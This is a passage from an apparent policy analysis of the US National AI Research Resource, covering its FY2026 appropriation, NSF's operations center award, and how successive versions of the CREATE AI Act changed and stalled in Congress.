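The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. That month, Congress was completing a spending agreement that gave the NAIRR $30 million for fiscal year 2026, according to *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) by COSSA, which represents social scientists in Washington. The $30 million is about 7 percent of the $440 million a year in the task force's plan, but Congress provided it while cutting NSF's overall budget by 3.4 percent.

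### The operations center

NSF invited proposals for the NAIRR Operations Center (NAIRR-OC) in September 2025 and announced the winner a year later. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the NAIRR-OC, together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Frank Würthwein directs both the San Diego center and the NAIRR-OC.

The center will build a single website for the whole NAIRR, coordinate the public and private providers, and train and support users. It must also set up a forum whose members elect their own chair and board. Separate teams have been running the pilot day to day, including allocating computing time. At first the center will work alongside them and plan how to take over their tasks. NSF will review the center's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five.

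This closely follows the task force's design, including the supervising office inside NSF and the rule that the operator doesn't choose the resource providers.

Michael Norman of UC San Diego and Dan Stanzione, who still runs the Texas center, both served on the task force, and the plan they helped write has now brought their universities some business. However, NSF opened the competition to other universities, nonprofits and companies, and few organisations have comparable experience of running national computing services.

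The award is $35 million over five years, or about $7 million a year. NSF's call for proposals and Bruch's announcement of the award both give $35 million as the total, though Tech Brew reported it as the annual amount. The task force had planned $60 million a year for the operator, so NSF has set it up with less than an eighth of the intended budget. Neither budget would pay for the machines that researchers use, and NSF explicitly bars the center from spending its award on them.

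### Where new machines might come from

More computing will have to come from donors or from other parts of NSF's budget. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI hubs, which bring together universities, local governments, companies and philanthropists. NSF expects to make about ten awards, at most one per state or multi-state region, so the average hub would get no more than $10 million for computing, data and training. The operations center will coordinate with the hubs, which could help smaller colleges more than another distant supercomputer would.

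NSF's largest investment is in Texas, where it is spending about $457 million on the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which includes the Horizon supercomputer. That is slightly more than the task force's entire budget for one year. NSF expects the facility to begin operating in the 2027 fiscal year. Stanzione says it will provide the computing that NAIRR users need for large-scale work, but they will share it with scientists from every other field.

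## What would the CREATE AI Act do, and how far has it got?

The CREATE AI Act would write the NAIRR into law but would not fund it. Members of both parties first introduced the Act in July 2023, and committees have approved versions of it three times. By the summer of 2026, neither chamber had voted on it. The current bills would do much less than the first because their sponsors removed most of the structure that the task force designed.

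Congress normally sets up a programme and funds it in separate acts. An authorization establishes the programme in law and may name a sum to spend on it, while an appropriation provides the money. The NAIRR has received an appropriation, but no law yet requires NSF to run it.

### What the 2023 bill would have set up

Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, introduced the Senate bill on 27 July 2023 with another Democrat and two Republicans. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2024) opens with findings that make much the same argument as Etchemendy and Li.

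The bill gave NSF a year to establish the NAIRR and took most of its design from the task force:

- A steering subcommittee of federal agencies would approve the operating plan, request the budget and help choose the operator and the suppliers. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would chair it and pick its members.
- A program management office inside NSF would oversee the NAIRR from day to day. The bill required at least three full-time staff, where the task force had wanted eight to ten.
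- An operating entity would have much the same job as in the task force's plan. The NSF office would review its work every year and could replace it.

Researchers, teachers and students in the United States could use the NAIRR if they belonged to a university, a nonprofit, a federal agency, a federally funded research center or a small business that had received federal money. NSF and OSTP could add other groups. Anyone working for the government of a listed country, such as China, could not take part. On eligibility, the bill followed the task force rather than HAI.

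The NAIRR would have to offer data, training, computing on both public machines and commercial clouds, and testbeds where researchers can measure how well AI systems work. All of this was "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NSF would have to provide only what Congress funded. The bill's approach to government data was cautious. It called for exploring ways to open up federal statistics but did not mention Medicare or veterans' records.

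It also set aside "a significant percentage" of each year's computing for projects mainly about privacy, ethics, safety and similar topics. That would have guaranteed some capacity for independent research on AI systems.

### The first attempt

Representatives Anna Eshoo and Michael McCaul sponsored the House version, H.R. 5077. The House Science Committee approved it in September 2024, along with eight other AI bills, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science Space and Technology Committee*.

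For that meeting, Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, drafted a replacement text. Her *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5077* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) would have authorized $430 million a year for fiscal years 2025–2030. The total of $2.58 billion is almost exactly the task force's estimate. Neither the Senate's 2023 bill nor any of the later bills specifies an amount.

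The Senate Commerce Committee formally reported its own amended text on 17 December 2024. This text dropped the steering subcommittee and instead required the NSF office to consult other agencies. It also dropped the share of computing reserved for safety and ethics. Both bills expired when the 118th Congress ended 17 days later.

### The bill of March 2025

After Eshoo retired, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, became the lead House sponsor. He and the Democrat Don Beyer introduced H.R. 2385, the *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), on 26 March 2025. It restores the steering subcommittee and the safety share, and otherwise stays close to the 2023 Senate bill.

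Some of the edits suit a Republican Congress. The bill's first goal in 2023 was to advance "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI, and in 2025 it became the "strategic development" of AI capabilities. The sponsors also removed the references to groups underrepresented in science and most references to civil rights. They kept a finding that the shortage of computing and data has led to "insufficient diversity" among AI researchers.

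The main addition is a section that lets the NAIRR accept cash, services and property from the private sector. Nextgov/FCW's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025) describes the new version as an attempt to ease the burden of funding the programme. Donations are unlikely to ease it much, because gifts to the pilot fell far short of the budget the task force proposed. Heavier reliance on donors would also make researchers more dependent on technology companies.

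### What changed in 2026

Senator Todd Young, a Republican, and the three other original sponsors introduced a much shorter bill, S. 4441, on 29 April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) puts the program office inside the part of NSF that already runs the pilot. The bill sets up no steering body, and the office would hire outside operators only "as needed". State governments could contribute resources, and congressional and court staff could use the NAIRR.

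*Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (Senator Todd Young's office, 2026) says the Act will focus on making AI safer, more reliable and more trustworthy, but the bill has almost nothing on this. It does require testbeds, but it leaves out the ethics reviews, audits and reserved computing that were in the 2023 version.

The House Science Committee rewrote H.R. 2385 on 25 June 2026 and approved it by 29 votes to 0. It described Obernolte's replacement text as "conforming and technical changes", but the changes are much larger than that. The draft it posted three days earlier, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (House Science Committee, 2026), removes the steering subcommittee and the program office. Under the draft, NSF's director "may" choose an outside operator but doesn't have to. The draft also cuts the long list of required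 computing and data services to a single sentence and removes the section on private cash, though companies could still donate services.

NSF would have to establish the NAIRR only if its director decided the pilot was successful. Lofgren's 2024 text had the same condition, and the 2026 draft repeats much of her wording but omits the $430 million.

The draft appears rushed. It identifies the pilot by Biden's executive order, which Trump had revoked 17 months earlier. It requires NSF to review resources for ethical and privacy problems under a section that has no rules on either. It also bars any institution that operates in a "foreign country of concern", which, read literally, could exclude an American university with a campus in China, such as New York University. The committee made one further change, an amendment by the Democrat Valerie Foushee to ensure that NAIRR resources work together.

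| Version | Steering body | NSF program office | Outside operator | When NSF must set up the NAIRR | Sum per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, July 2023 | Yes, OSTP as chair | Yes | Required | Within a year | None |
| Lofgren's House text, September 2024 | Yes, with OSTP, NSF and a third agency as co-chairs | No | Required | If the pilot succeeds and money is available | $430 million |
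| Senate committee text, December 2024 | No | Yes | Required | Within a year | None |
| House bill, March 2025 | Yes, OSTP as chair | Yes | Required | Within a year | None |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | No | Yes | As needed | Within a year | None |
| House committee draft, June 2026 | No | No | Optional | If the pilot succeeds | None |

### What would the Act add now?

When Obernolte reintroduced the bill in 2025, FedScoop reported that the NAIRR needed a law to continue its work. NSF has since continued that work without one and has already chosen an operator, which the House draft would permit it to do.

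The main benefit of a law would be to make the NAIRR permanent. NSF set up the operations center at its own discretion and could decline to renew the award after five years. Under the Senate bill, NSF would have to keep a NAIRR unless Congress changed the law. The House draft protects it much less, because it sets no test for whether the pilot has succeeded and no deadline for deciding. A director who wanted to end the programme could declare the pilot a failure or never reach a decision.

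Both bills also specify who may apply, require a free level of access and let NSF keep any fees it charges for use beyond that level. The House draft expressly allows other agencies to contribute money as well as machines, which could help a programme that relies on so many agencies.

Neither bill would provide money for computers or name a sum for Congress to spend. A named sum would give supporters a figure to hold appropriators to, although appropriators can provide less than a law authorizes. Without one, each year's negotiation will most likely start from the $30 million that Congress has already provided. The House committee does name sums for some AI programmes. On the same day, it approved a bill that would authorize funding for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

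### Is the bill "low-hanging fruit"?

On 31 October 2023, the day after Biden ordered the NAIRR pilot, Etchemendy called on Congress to take the NAIRR beyond a pilot. Most of HAI's advocacy for the Act came from Russell Wald, who wrote articles supporting it in August 2023 and November 2024. He called the bill "low-hanging fruit" with broad support. An open letter with 78 signatories also backed the Act in November 2024.

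Wald was right that few people oppose the Act. The 2026 committee vote was unanimous, and the Senate sponsors have been evenly split between the two parties since 2023. Young's announcement lists as supporters Indiana University, the AI Policy Network and several industry groups, including TechNet and the Business Software Alliance. Daniel Colson, who directs the AI Policy Network, argued that the Act would help scientists test AI models independently and support research on keeping advanced systems under control. *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (House Science Committee, 2026) lists IEEE-USA, which represents engineers, among those endorsing the House bill. Neither list includes HAI.

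But the support is shallow. LegiScan's *US HB2385* lists 35 sponsors in the House, or 8 percent of its members. Republicans control the chamber, but 26 of the sponsors are Democrats. The American Institute of Physics page *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026) lists five cosponsors for the Senate bill as of June. Even a bill that is easy to agree with can fail, because party leaders decide what gets time on the floor. Few voters will notice if researchers get less computing, so leaders lose little by putting the bill off.

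Observers have named mostly financial and political obstacles to the bill. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents computing departments and laboratories, warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that the bill faced new challenges under the Trump administration. The administration turned out to favour the NAIRR itself, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, now argues that the bill would help achieve the goals of Trump's AI Action Plan. But the administration also tried to cut NSF's budget by more than half. An agency defending its existing grants has little to spare for a new commitment, which may explain why the recent bills require so little of NSF.

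Supporters have responded to concerns about cost by making the Act cheaper, through private gifts in 2025 and a smaller structure in 2026. They also say that failing to act does harm. Young warned of losing the lead in AI to China, and Senator Cory Booker said that the expense of AI research had pushed too many researchers "to the sidelines". Booker's point is close to Etchemendy's original argument, but it is a case for spending money, and his bill provides no funding.

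### Could a larger bill carry it?

H.R. 2385 had not advanced beyond the committee vote by 2 September 2026, according to LegiScan. In mid-September, St. George reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (2026) that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards.

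The Act was one of ten AI bills that the House Science Committee approved together in June. Another, the AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act, would have the government's standards agency advise other agencies on preparing their data for AI training. Its guidelines would be voluntary, but it could do more than the current CREATE AI Act for the government data that HAI asked for. The ten remain separate bills, so the House could pass some without the others.

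Congress may also put the NAIRR into a broader AI law. LegiScan lists H.R. 8516, from April 2026, as related to the CREATE AI Act. The House referred H.R. 8516 to seven committees, any of which could slow it down. In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of another large bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would write existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years.

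A package like that would get more attention from party leaders than the NAIRR would alone, and Obernolte is a lead sponsor of both bills. But the fight over state laws would probably do the NAIRR more harm than good. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Legislators who do not object to a research programme could vote against the package to protect their states' laws.

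The annual defence bill looks like a better vehicle for the CREATE AI Act, because Congress passes one every year. Congress created the NAIRR task force through the defence bill for fiscal year 2021.

Any version that has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce the Act under a new number and take it back to the committees, and the 29–0 vote would no longer count.
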